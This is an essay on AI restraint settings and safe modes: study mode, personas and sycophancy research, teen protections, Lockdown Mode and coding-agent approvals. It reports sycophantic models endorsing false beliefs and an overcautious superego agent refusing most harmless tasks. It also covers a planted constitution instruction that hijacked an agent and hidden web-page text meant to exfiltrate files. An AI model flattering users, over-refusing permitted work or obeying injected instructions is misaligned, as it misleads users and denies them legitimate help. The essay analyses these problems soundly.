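The firmest restraints in ChatGPT now are controlled by someone other than the user. Parents choose the days and times for study hours, when a teenager's new chats start in study mode. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* distinguishes these from quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT at all. Both are off until a parent sets them.

Study hours only set how a new chat starts, so parents can't assume that study mode will stay on until the chat ends. A teenager who opens a chat at 3.55 p.m. can presumably keep using it for full answers after study hours begin at four. Study hours also don't cover custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT adapted for a particular purpose) or Projects (groups of related chats).

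Study mode is harder to turn off when a university requires it, though the same exceptions apply for custom GPTs and Projects. The exception for custom GPTs may not matter for long, since OpenAI's release notes for business and education customers refer to their retirement. A student may also have a personal ChatGPT account, which the university doesn't control.

In the model, a gap that the student knows about can undo most of a lock's benefit, because τ depends on the best option still available. In practice, gaps probably matter less for impulsive lapses than for planned ones. Opening a chat before study hours begin takes forethought, and a student who is suddenly fed up in the evening may not have opened one. But a student who sets out to avoid study mode every day will soon learn to open one beforehand.

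ChatGPT for Teens also has a softer measure: it reminds teenagers about study mode when it detects that they are trying to get out of doing an assignment. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* points out that teenagers can ignore these reminders, and recommends setting study hours after school. Like a written contract, a reminder leaves the answer available, but it has the advantage of appearing when the teenager is deciding what to do. The Python students had similarly suggested more frequent prompts about their rules.

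### What firmer restraint costs

A lock takes away useful help along with harmful help. In the worked example, using the AI on the long project is worth 0.945 in the current period, and a lock leaves the researcher with 0.52. That loss may be worthwhile for someone building a skill, but the nurse who needs a plain answer on shift gets nothing in return for it. A locked mode can also leave students stuck when they have run out of ideas, as some of the chemistry students had.

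Conditions for release can reduce this drawback, but checking the user's work suits only tasks where the assistant can recognise a real attempt. An attempt is easier to recognise in an argument, which has to be written out, than in a maths problem that a student has thought about for half an hour without writing anything.

Firmer restrictions may also drive more people to other tools, which some students in the guardrails experiment already used. A student who leaves for an unrestricted competitor loses the hints along with the restrictions, and the company loses a customer when she most wants its product. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep the mode easy to turn off, whatever they think about learning.

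Most of the firm designs also take control away from the user. Parents set study hours, universities require study mode, and the researchers who built the timing algorithm decided what it should reward. Any of them may know more than the student about how people learn, but their aims may differ from the student's. A lock, for example, would have frustrated the student who wanted only the points. Padiyath and colleagues warn that judging students for using AI can lead them to hide it rather than stop.

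Teenagers keep some control over study hours. They must accept a parent's invitation to link accounts, and they can end the link at any time, although ChatGPT then notifies the parent. For a teenager who wants the restraint, that notification may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it makes leaving on a whim awkward.

### No lock for adults

No major assistant appears to let adults lock themselves into a restraint mode. The locks from Google and Microsoft are for schools and other organisations, and OpenAI's required study mode is for universities. OpenAI compares its Trusted Contact feature for adults with parental controls, but that feature lets a person choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if ChatGPT identifies a serious concern about suicide.

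A 17-year-old therefore has a better way to bind herself than an 18-year-old. She can invite a parent to link accounts and ask them to set study hours on weekday evenings, and she can't change the schedule unless she ends the link. OpenAI's launch announcement said that teenagers could choose study hours too, but its help pages describe them as a setting that parents manage. When ChatGPT identifies her as 18, it removes the controls and ends the link. For many students, this will happen shortly before university, where they have more freedom over how they work and nobody checks whether they do it.

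An adult can improvise a way to keep herself in study mode, but not very well. She could use a website blocker to shut herself out of ChatGPT after midnight, but that would normally block study mode too. She could ask a flatmate to change her password, but then she would have to wake the flatmate to get a hint. Ulysses could still hear the song when his crew tied him up, whereas these methods also cut her off from the help she wants.

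OpenAI has already built most of what an adult lock would need. Study hours provide the schedule, required study mode hides the button, and the notice to parents could go to a friend instead. An adult version could let the student choose the hours and exempt her job or a particular course in advance. It could also cover existing chats and Projects, and let her leave after a delay if she still wanted to. It wouldn't block the other chatbots on her phone, so she would have to want the restraint enough not to open them.

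## Is choosing a persona a way of choosing values?

Someone who turns on study mode knows it will withhold some help. Choosing a persona seems less consequential. When OpenAI launched its presets, Simo wrote that they change the model's style, not its capabilities. If that is right, people who disagree about religion or politics can pick different personas and still get the same AI.

Style and substance are harder to separate when the honest answer is unwelcome. A friend who reads a bad business plan can kindly say that it will lose money, but many friends leave out the warning. If ChatGPT leaves it out because the user picked Friendly, the user has chosen comfort over accuracy, although the menu mentioned neither. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful.

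### Does warmth cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had a model rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts, and trained the five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

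The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The warm model offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!", while the original model answers that it is a sphere.

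Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and maths, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Simo's claim that capabilities stay the same could therefore be true of a persona that gives more wrong answers, because the model can still work out the right answer but is less likely to give it to someone who seems to want a different one.

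Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think that the declines attributed to warmth are a side effect of training. They trained three open models on 15,870 conversations in three versions: one with the original replies, as a control, one with a warm tone throughout, and one with a tone that suited the subject. Training on the original replies harmed performance about as much as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either. In nine comparisons, covering each model on trivia, misconception and medical questions, the warm version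 scored lower than the control in four, higher in four and the same in one.

This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. If training alone were the cause, the cold models should have got worse too. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, and the damage from that much training may have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

Their results do show one consistent drawback. They tested whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. Models trained to be warm about everything did worse than models trained to match their tone to the subject. This held for all three models and both sets of training data they tried. So the problem may be less warmth itself than warmth in the wrong place, such as in a reply to a factual question.

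### Personas made by instruction

ChatGPT's presets rely on hidden instructions, but OpenAI has also trained its models to adopt personas, and that training spread the Nerdy persona's mentions of goblins. Instructions to be warm seem to have weaker and less predictable effects than training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system message for three models, accuracy fell less than it did after warmth training, and it didn't fall in every test. The largest drop was 14 points, which occurred in one model when users stated a false belief.

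Shi and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and the task. A general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because such a detailed prompt helped it reason. A selective instruction, to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score and lowered its maths score by about one point. The behaviour this instruction describes is close to that of the single, adaptable assistant that Simo said most people want.

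Instructions about agreement have a much larger effect than instructions about warmth. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote three personas for GPT-5.4-mini and compared them with the default model. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its mind only for new evidence or good reasons. A mildly flattering persona looked for reasons the user might be right and disagreed very gently. A strongly flattering persona put agreement first, even over accuracy.

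| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy after a user pushes a wrong answer | Cleared both sides of the same quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| None | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly flattering | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly flattering | 54% | 9% | 63% |

For the last column, Naveed and Fain gave the model 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often it told both people they were not in the wrong.

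The model knew the same amount with every persona, but the instructions changed how much weight it gave that knowledge when a user insisted on something false. A user who picked one of these personas would therefore be choosing how far the model should put truth ahead of harmony, which is a choice about values however the persona was labeled.

The strongly flattering persona is an extreme case, and OpenAI's rules are meant to stop its presets from making ChatGPT less objective. Users who write their own instructions have more freedom to make it less objective. None of these studies tested ChatGPT's presets, so it is unknown whether Friendly agrees with users' mistakes more often than Efficient does. OpenAI could easily test this by asking the same questions under each preset, with and without a false belief or a sad remark from the user, and could publish the results beside the menu.

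A persona can also make a model less sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. The models replied to thousands of opinions that ended with a phrase such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. But in those nine, the average character agreed less than the model did with no character. Llama agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and an average of 5% of the time when playing a character.

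People who never open the persona menu accept the developer's balance between honesty and agreement, which is not neutral. On one set of opinion questions with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain's model agreed with the user 72% of the time with no persona and 55% of the time with the objective persona.

### Choosing values by name

Users could also choose values openly. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025), Watson, Amer and colleagues propose a menu of "creed constitutions", written sets of rules for, say, a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or material suitable for schools. The user picks one or more and sets how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement).

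A second AI, the "superego agent", then checks the first one's plans before it acts. Suppose a user sets the vegan constitution to 5 and asks an assistant to buy food for a picnic. One program finds products and another pays for them, and the superego runs between these two steps. It first compares the plan with a "universal ethical floor", basic rules that apply whatever the user has chosen, and blocks anything that violates them. It then checks the plan against the user's constitutions. If the basket contains cheese, it blocks the purchase, because the user made the rule absolute. With a lower setting, it might suggest a substitute. If two rules conflict or a case is unclear, it asks the user.

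This comes much closer than a persona does to OpenAI's 2023 proposal to let users define their AI's values. The label names the value, and the user can read the rules behind it. Watson and colleagues built a working prototype and connected it to Claude.

However, their main tests used no creeds, only the ethical floor. They ran the superego on two standard sets of harmful requests. In the first, the share of harmful replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 9.1% to 2.1%. In the second, which covers tasks that an AI carries out for the user, Gemini refused 53% of harmful tasks on its own and 99% with the superego. These results suggest that a second model can catch much of what the first lets through, but they don't show that a vegan and an observant Jew would each get an assistant that respects their rules.

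The superego also refused too much at first. With Gemini, refusals of harmless tasks rose from about 5% to about 75%. With Claude Sonnet 4, they rose from 2% to 52%, until two rounds of changes to the written rules brought them back to 2%. The revised version still refused 97% of harmful tasks, compared with 72% for Claude alone. These plain-language edits required no retraining, which is encouraging. Watson and colleagues avoided writing rules for particular test items, but they made the edits after seeing results on the same test, so a new set of tasks would be a fairer check.

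The creeds themselves had only informal trials, which exposed some problems. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions at once to plan a picnic, the model used only a few of them. To justify its choices, it cited a "Rawlsian" constitution and a "Trauma-Aware" one, neither of which existed. Conflicts between creeds are also unresolved. One idea is to give each rule a weight and have the AI minimise the total weight of the rules it breaks, but then somebody has to decide how much breaking the Sabbath counts compared with breaking a vegan diet.

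The prototype includes a marketplace where people can publish constitutions and adapt other people's. To test what a bad one could do, the researchers hid an instruction in a constitution to ignore requests on a certain topic and write a poem about trees instead. The superego obeyed at first, but began to resist after repeated attempts. A malicious author could hide a more harmful instruction, and few users will read every clause of a constitution whose title seems to explain it, such as "Vegan Constitution". Watson and colleagues propose ratings and a way to flag bad entries, but users would still depend on strangers to state their values.

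Watson and colleagues had not yet run trials with users, so nobody knows which creeds people would pick or how they would set the dials. They warn that an AI aligned with one individual could amplify that person's worst impulses.

### What people reward

An assistant shaped by users' approval can end up flattering them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update about a week later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had been trying to improve the default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

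OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. Simo's presets followed seven months later. More choice helps people who found the flattery unpleasant more than it helps people who enjoyed it.

A menu has one advantage over a thumbs-up button, which people press just after reading a compliment. They can choose a persona calmly and in advance, as a reflective choice requires. But a reflective choice also requires knowing what they are choosing. Someone might pick Candid to have more of their mistakes pointed out, but if OpenAI is right that personas change only the manner of the answers, they will get the same corrections in blunter words.

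People favour honesty when asked in general terms. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But in Naveed and Fain's experiment, the objective persona was the most accurate and the least liked. They had 200 Americans talk with a randomly assigned persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 3.7 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly flattering one, and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the model without a persona.

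People did not rate the flattering personas above the ordinary model, though. They seem to have penalised disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model already flattered them enough. The instructions changed both the disagreement and the way the persona expressed it, so it is unclear which of the two people disliked. And the discussions were about opinions, so nobody was knowingly choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

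Flattery can affect what people do after the conversation, according to two earlier experiments that Naveed and Fain summarise. Cheng and colleagues found that after discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI, people were more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, by contrast, the persona made no clear difference to how often people changed their opinions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% of those with the ordinary model.

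The people in Naveed and Fain's experiment did not choose their persona. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) came closer to offering a choice by asking 148 students to rank three chatbots for advice on a personal problem: an ordinary one, a coach and a friend. Students who trusted AI more leaned towards the friend, while those who trusted it less preferred the ordinary chatbot. The choice was hypothetical, but if the pattern holds in practice and friendly personas do make more mistakes, the people most drawn to them may also be the least likely to check what they hear.

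### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real use. They had an AI classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they might weaken the user's own judgement, by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to express their values. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages with emojis, which the users appeared to send almost unchanged, and advised them on how many hours to wait.

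The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some of these users were probably right to be pleased, since a person who wants help with a difficult message gets it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they stress that deferring is not harmful in itself. The people who give ratings may also be unusual, and the classification measures the risk of harm rather than actual harm.

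A few users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, telling Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. The researchers could see such remarks only if users made them in the same conversation, so they must have missed many. Regret is also a poor guide when the harm is a false belief, because most users who seemed to have acted on one still held it. A company that judged its personas by their ratings could therefore end up promoting the ones that do the most to replace users' own judgement.

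### A husband who always agrees

Simo explains the danger by imagining that she could fully edit her husband's traits. She might think about making him always agree with her, but that would clearly be a bad idea. The best people in our lives listen and adapt, but they also challenge us. Simo wants the same from AI, and says that where to draw the line is one of the main questions OpenAI debates.

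The edited husband would be a disappointment partly because his agreement would carry no information. If he praised every business plan, nobody could tell from his praise whether a particular plan was good. The strongly flattering persona comes close to this. 63% of the time, it told both sides of the same quarrel that they were in the right, so someone who consults it after an argument learns very little about who was at fault.

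But the comparison is limited. Editing a husband would also wrong him, and he is supposed to be a partner for life, while an assistant can be one voice among many. A person with blunt colleagues and an argumentative sister may reasonably want some encouragement from a machine. Simo's example shows why choosing constant agreement would be unwise, but it doesn't show that a company should refuse to sell it.

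On one view, that refusal would be paternalism, because the company would be overriding adults' choices for their own good. The reader who told Simo that ChatGPT was like a friend wrote that it had helped them get over psychological abuse. They argued that a digital friend is available at 3 a.m. and that having one had left them with more patience for other people. They also warned that if careful companies don't meet this need, less scrupulous ones will. Another reader complained that pushback from an AI "can just become paternalism" when someone is trying to get something done.

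The kind of comfort the first reader describes does not require false agreement. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy, uses 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair open with the same warm sentence and give the same reasoning, but one ends with the conclusion the facts support and the other endorses the user. Another of its examples is a warm reply to someone who had led another person to expect a job. The reply expresses sympathy for the awkward position and says there was probably no malice, but also says that the promise "created real harm". An older automatic scorer flagged this reply as sycophantic, so some published rates of sycophancy may include replies that were kind but not sycophantic.

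People also want an AI to agree with them about many things that are not matters of fact. In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues worry about assistants that mirror their users, but they ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when no answer is the true one. If someone has thought hard about moving to the countryside and decided to go, an assistant that keeps arguing for the city is no more accurate than one that helps plan the move. For questions that have a right answer, Tolety and colleagues would let personalisation change only the style of the response.

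This leaves a smaller disagreement than the word "paternalism" suggests. A company can offer warmth, encouragement and support for a user's own decisions without changing its answers to factual questions. The charge of paternalism is strongest against a company that refuses to let an adult knowingly choose an assistant that agrees even with their mistakes. Such a persona could be harmless for someone who wants to vent for ten minutes, if its name made clear what it did. There is little evidence that it would seriously harm most users. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four personas, and the finished emails were about equally good with all four.

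Restricting personas would also miss much of the problem. Most of the strongly attached users that Sharma and colleagues studied were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created. OpenAI's most notoriously sycophantic model was also a default, not something users had selected.

A better reason for limits is that a user's choice can harm other people. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the person who lost a chance of reconciliation had no say in which AI the other person consulted. A company that stops its assistant from taking sides based on one person's account is protecting someone other than the user, so the limit isn't paternalistic.

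Some users will want an assistant that argues with them, and for these users the objective persona is a kind of restraint mode. They choose it for their own good and, judging by the ratings, will probably enjoy it less. They also face the same problem as the student with study mode, because they can pick an objective assistant in the morning and switch to a flattering one that evening after a fight at home.

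## Do safe modes protect the people who need them?

Someone who chooses a flattering persona mostly risks their own judgement. Safe modes are meant to prevent more serious harm, such as a teenager asking how to hurt herself, and some of that harm affects people who did not choose the settings. A safe mode's protection therefore depends on who can turn it off and whom it is supposed to protect.

| Who holds the switch | To protect the user | To protect someone else |
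|---|---|---|
| The user | An adult hides posts about eating disorders | A programmer makes a coding agent ask before it changes a company's database |
| A parent | A parent blocks ChatGPT overnight | A parent turns off image generation so that a child can't use it to mock a classmate |
| A company or institution | OpenAI puts teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens | A law firm limits its assistant's internet access to keep clients' files private |

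A safe mode that users control mainly helps people who already want protection. A woman recovering from an eating disorder may hide posts about dieting because she knows how they affect her. Someone at the height of the illness may go looking for those posts and is unlikely to turn on a filter. A voluntary mode does even less for people whom users might harm. A boy who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate won't select a mode that stops him from making one, and the classmate has no control over his settings.

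### Modes for teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI applies automatically, includes a filter called "Reduce sensitive content" that teenagers can't turn off. The filter covers graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports an outside test of more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the August launch and half after. The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk for under-18s. Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, as it had before the launch, and wouldn't give a supposed 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories. Its limit on violent roleplay was weaker. When a tester asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't play that out, then began narrating the scene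 in the next sentence.

Psychiatrists had also picked out 201 messages that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch:

| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
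| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT referred teenagers to an adult more often but gave them a hotline less often. For messages about depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. Counting referrals is also an imperfect way to measure care, because ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD that didn't need one, and clinicians judged much of its advice in real crises to be sound. Still, the drop in hotline referrals is the opposite of what parents would expect from a teen mode.

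The mode also misses teenagers whom OpenAI takes for adults. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, and its testers then spent a week posing as much younger users, sending about 1,000 messages on topics such as locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. OpenAI didn't switch any of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's age estimate also draws on how people use an account over time, so it might have changed after longer use. Until the estimate changes, a 14-year-old who enters a false birth year has in effect opted out, and the teenagers who most dislike the restrictions have the strongest reason to lie.

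### Quiet hours and alerts to parents

A teenager can escape study hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. Quiet hours are harder to escape because they block ChatGPT completely, but testers got around them by changing the device's time zone.

Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about self-harm and disordered eating. According to OpenAI, trained reviewers check each concern first, and the alert doesn't include the conversation. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, and testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. Four alerts arrived for accounts that testers had used for weeks, one of them three days after the first serious message.

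Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Only some of the test accounts met that condition. Four alerts are too few to establish what triggers them, but the missing alerts are a problem whatever the reason.

Alerts can be faster. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But apps sold as therapy can still be unsafe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one of the most popular therapy apps available to teenagers an unacceptable risk.

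A parent isn't always the right person to alert. One character the testers played was a suicidal 14-year-old girl living with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put a real girl in her position in more danger. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and only adults can use Trusted Contact to choose someone else to be alerted.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one, and that parents won't be able to tell. An unreliable alert could leave a child worse off than no alert if parents watch less closely because they expect one.

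### Other chatbots and companion apps

Common Sense Media has also criticised other companies' protections for children. It rated the child and teen versions of Gemini "high risk" (*Google Gemini dubbed 'high risk' for kids and teens*). In January, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was poor at identifying under-18s and often produced sexual and violent material. Those tests included Grok's Kids Mode, according to TechCrunch's *'Among the worst we've seen'*. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children, so tests by other groups would be a useful check on its ratings.

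A content filter may miss the main danger of companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. James Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, says in *New report finds AI companion chatbots 'failing the most basic tests'* that the apps' makers design them to create "emotional attachment and dependency". A filter can remove sexual content from a conversation without making the user less attached. ChatGPT has a milder form of this problem. The teen version declined to be a tester's romantic partner, but when another tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

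### Lockdown Mode

A voluntary safe mode makes more sense for people who know they are at risk. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The setting defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page to make ChatGPT send them the user's files.

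Lockdown Mode limits the connections through which ChatGPT could send those files. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and it can't carry out web tasks in agent mode or write long research reports. The hidden text can still make an answer wrong. But because the mode removes ways to send data out instead of telling the model to be careful, it can protect the files even if the model follows the hidden text. Study mode, by contrast, relies on the model following its instructions.

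A user with a personal account can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat in a couple of clicks. An attacker can't do this directly, but might persuade the user to do it by manipulating the AI's reply. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, so low take-up wouldn't necessarily mean it had failed.

The files may also concern other people. Leaving the mode off puts a lawyer's clients at risk, even though they have never seen the setting. In a managed workspace, an administrator can assign staff to Lockdown Mode, and only the workspace's owner can then release them. This protects clients better than relying on each lawyer to remember to turn the mode on.

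### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

An adult mode lets users opt in to fewer limits instead of more. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced one for ChatGPT that would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to launch it that December, then delayed it twice. The company said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*.

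OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advisers had warned that users could become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and that age checks could fail and let in millions of minors. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned mode indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still applied its usual restrictions to adults who asked for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

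Age checks matter more for an adult mode than for a teen mode. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult is annoyed and has to prove their age, but a teenager it mistakes for an adult gets material it meant to keep from them. A check that wrongly passed 5% of 50 million teenagers would let in 2.5 million. This is a reason to improve the checks, but it doesn't show that adults who pass them should be refused adult mode.

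### How many households accept a filter

British broadband companies have tested, on a large scale, whether people accept a safe mode when someone asks them directly. In 2013 the four largest agreed with the government to ask every new customer whether to filter material unsuitable for children. They called this an "unavoidable choice", but the box for the filter was already ticked, as SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* notes. A customer who simply clicked "next" got the filter. The companies later asked existing customers too. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published these rates of take-up:

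| Provider | New customers, 2014 | New and existing customers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |

The 2014 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters*, except TalkTalk's, which is from ISPreview. ISPreview's *Broadband ISP Subscribers Shun Adult UK Internet Content Filters* (2015) gives most of the later figures, and News Sniffer's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom* gives BT's.

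The ticked box clearly didn't lead most people to keep the filter, since at three of the four companies more than nine in ten new customers turned it down. Sky went further and switched the filter on for customers who ignored the question, which probably explains why its take-up was the highest in 2015. A default has most effect on people who never answer, and few people leave a question unanswered when they can't avoid it. TalkTalk's 36% take-up shows that a filter can also be popular without Sky's approach, though TalkTalk had offered its filter for longer than the others.

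These figures don't show how many children went unprotected. A couple without children has little reason to want a family filter, and nobody recorded which households had children. Virgin had also put the question to only 35% of its new customers, according to Expert Reviews' *Ofcom*. ISPreview's *Over Half of UK Parents Aware of Network-Level ISP Content Filters* (2019) reports a more useful later survey of parents, in which just over half knew about the filters and only about a third used them.

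Less is known about parental controls on AI services. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They gave no figure, and noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many ChatGPT accounts were linked. Teenagers whose parents never link an account can't trigger an alert. Parents with little time to supervise a child probably also have little time to set up the controls.

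### When people approve everything

Safe modes for coding agents limit what an AI does to a computer rather than what it writes. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or file change. This seems like the most careful setting, and people use it less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

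Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop reviewing every action and step in when something needs attention. The numbers fit that, but the difference could also arise because someone who approves each step can stop Claude by refusing the next request, while someone who has turned the requests off has to interrupt.

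There is better evidence that users who approve every step don't check them very carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. They may find it easier to judge one plan than to stay alert through many small requests.

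Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid professional testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

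The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially when people let Claude run for longer. But data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

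More automatic approval therefore doesn't have to mean less care, as long as something reliable replaces the person. But in a quarter of interactive sessions, users started Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, where neither a person nor auto mode reviews the commands. A company with customer records on the system has good reason not to leave that choice to each programmer.

### Britain's duty to offer adults a choice

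Section 15 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 will soon require some large platforms to offer adults optional safe modes. Platforms must offer features that make users less likely to see certain legal content, or that warn them about it. This content consists of abuse, incitement to hatred, and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The features must be easy to find, and adults must also be able to filter out users who haven't verified their identity.

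Parliament argued about whether these tools should be on by default. Ministers had already removed rules on legal but harmful content for adults from the bill, which made the optional tools more important. Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments to turn them on for everyone (Carnegie UK, 2023). Lord Knight supported the idea because most people don't have time to manage such settings, which he compared to cookie notices and unsubscribing from junk email. He asked for tools that are on by default but easy to turn off (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

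Another peer argued that "nobody's freedom of expression" would suffer from such a default, according to Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023). That goes too far, because although users could still post whatever they liked, a default filter would hide lawful posts from people who hadn't asked for one, and filters make mistakes. Critics of the broadband filters warned that the filters could block legitimate pages about sexual health and domestic violence. Similarly, a woman who writes about recovering from self-harm could lose many of her readers if a default filter hid her posts.

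The Act lets a platform start with the features on or off, but the platform must ask every registered adult at the earliest possible opportunity whether to keep or change each setting, and must keep asking until they respond. Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) repeats these rules in its proposed code. Judging by the broadband figures, most people who respond will probably decline the filters, but those who want one won't have to search for it.

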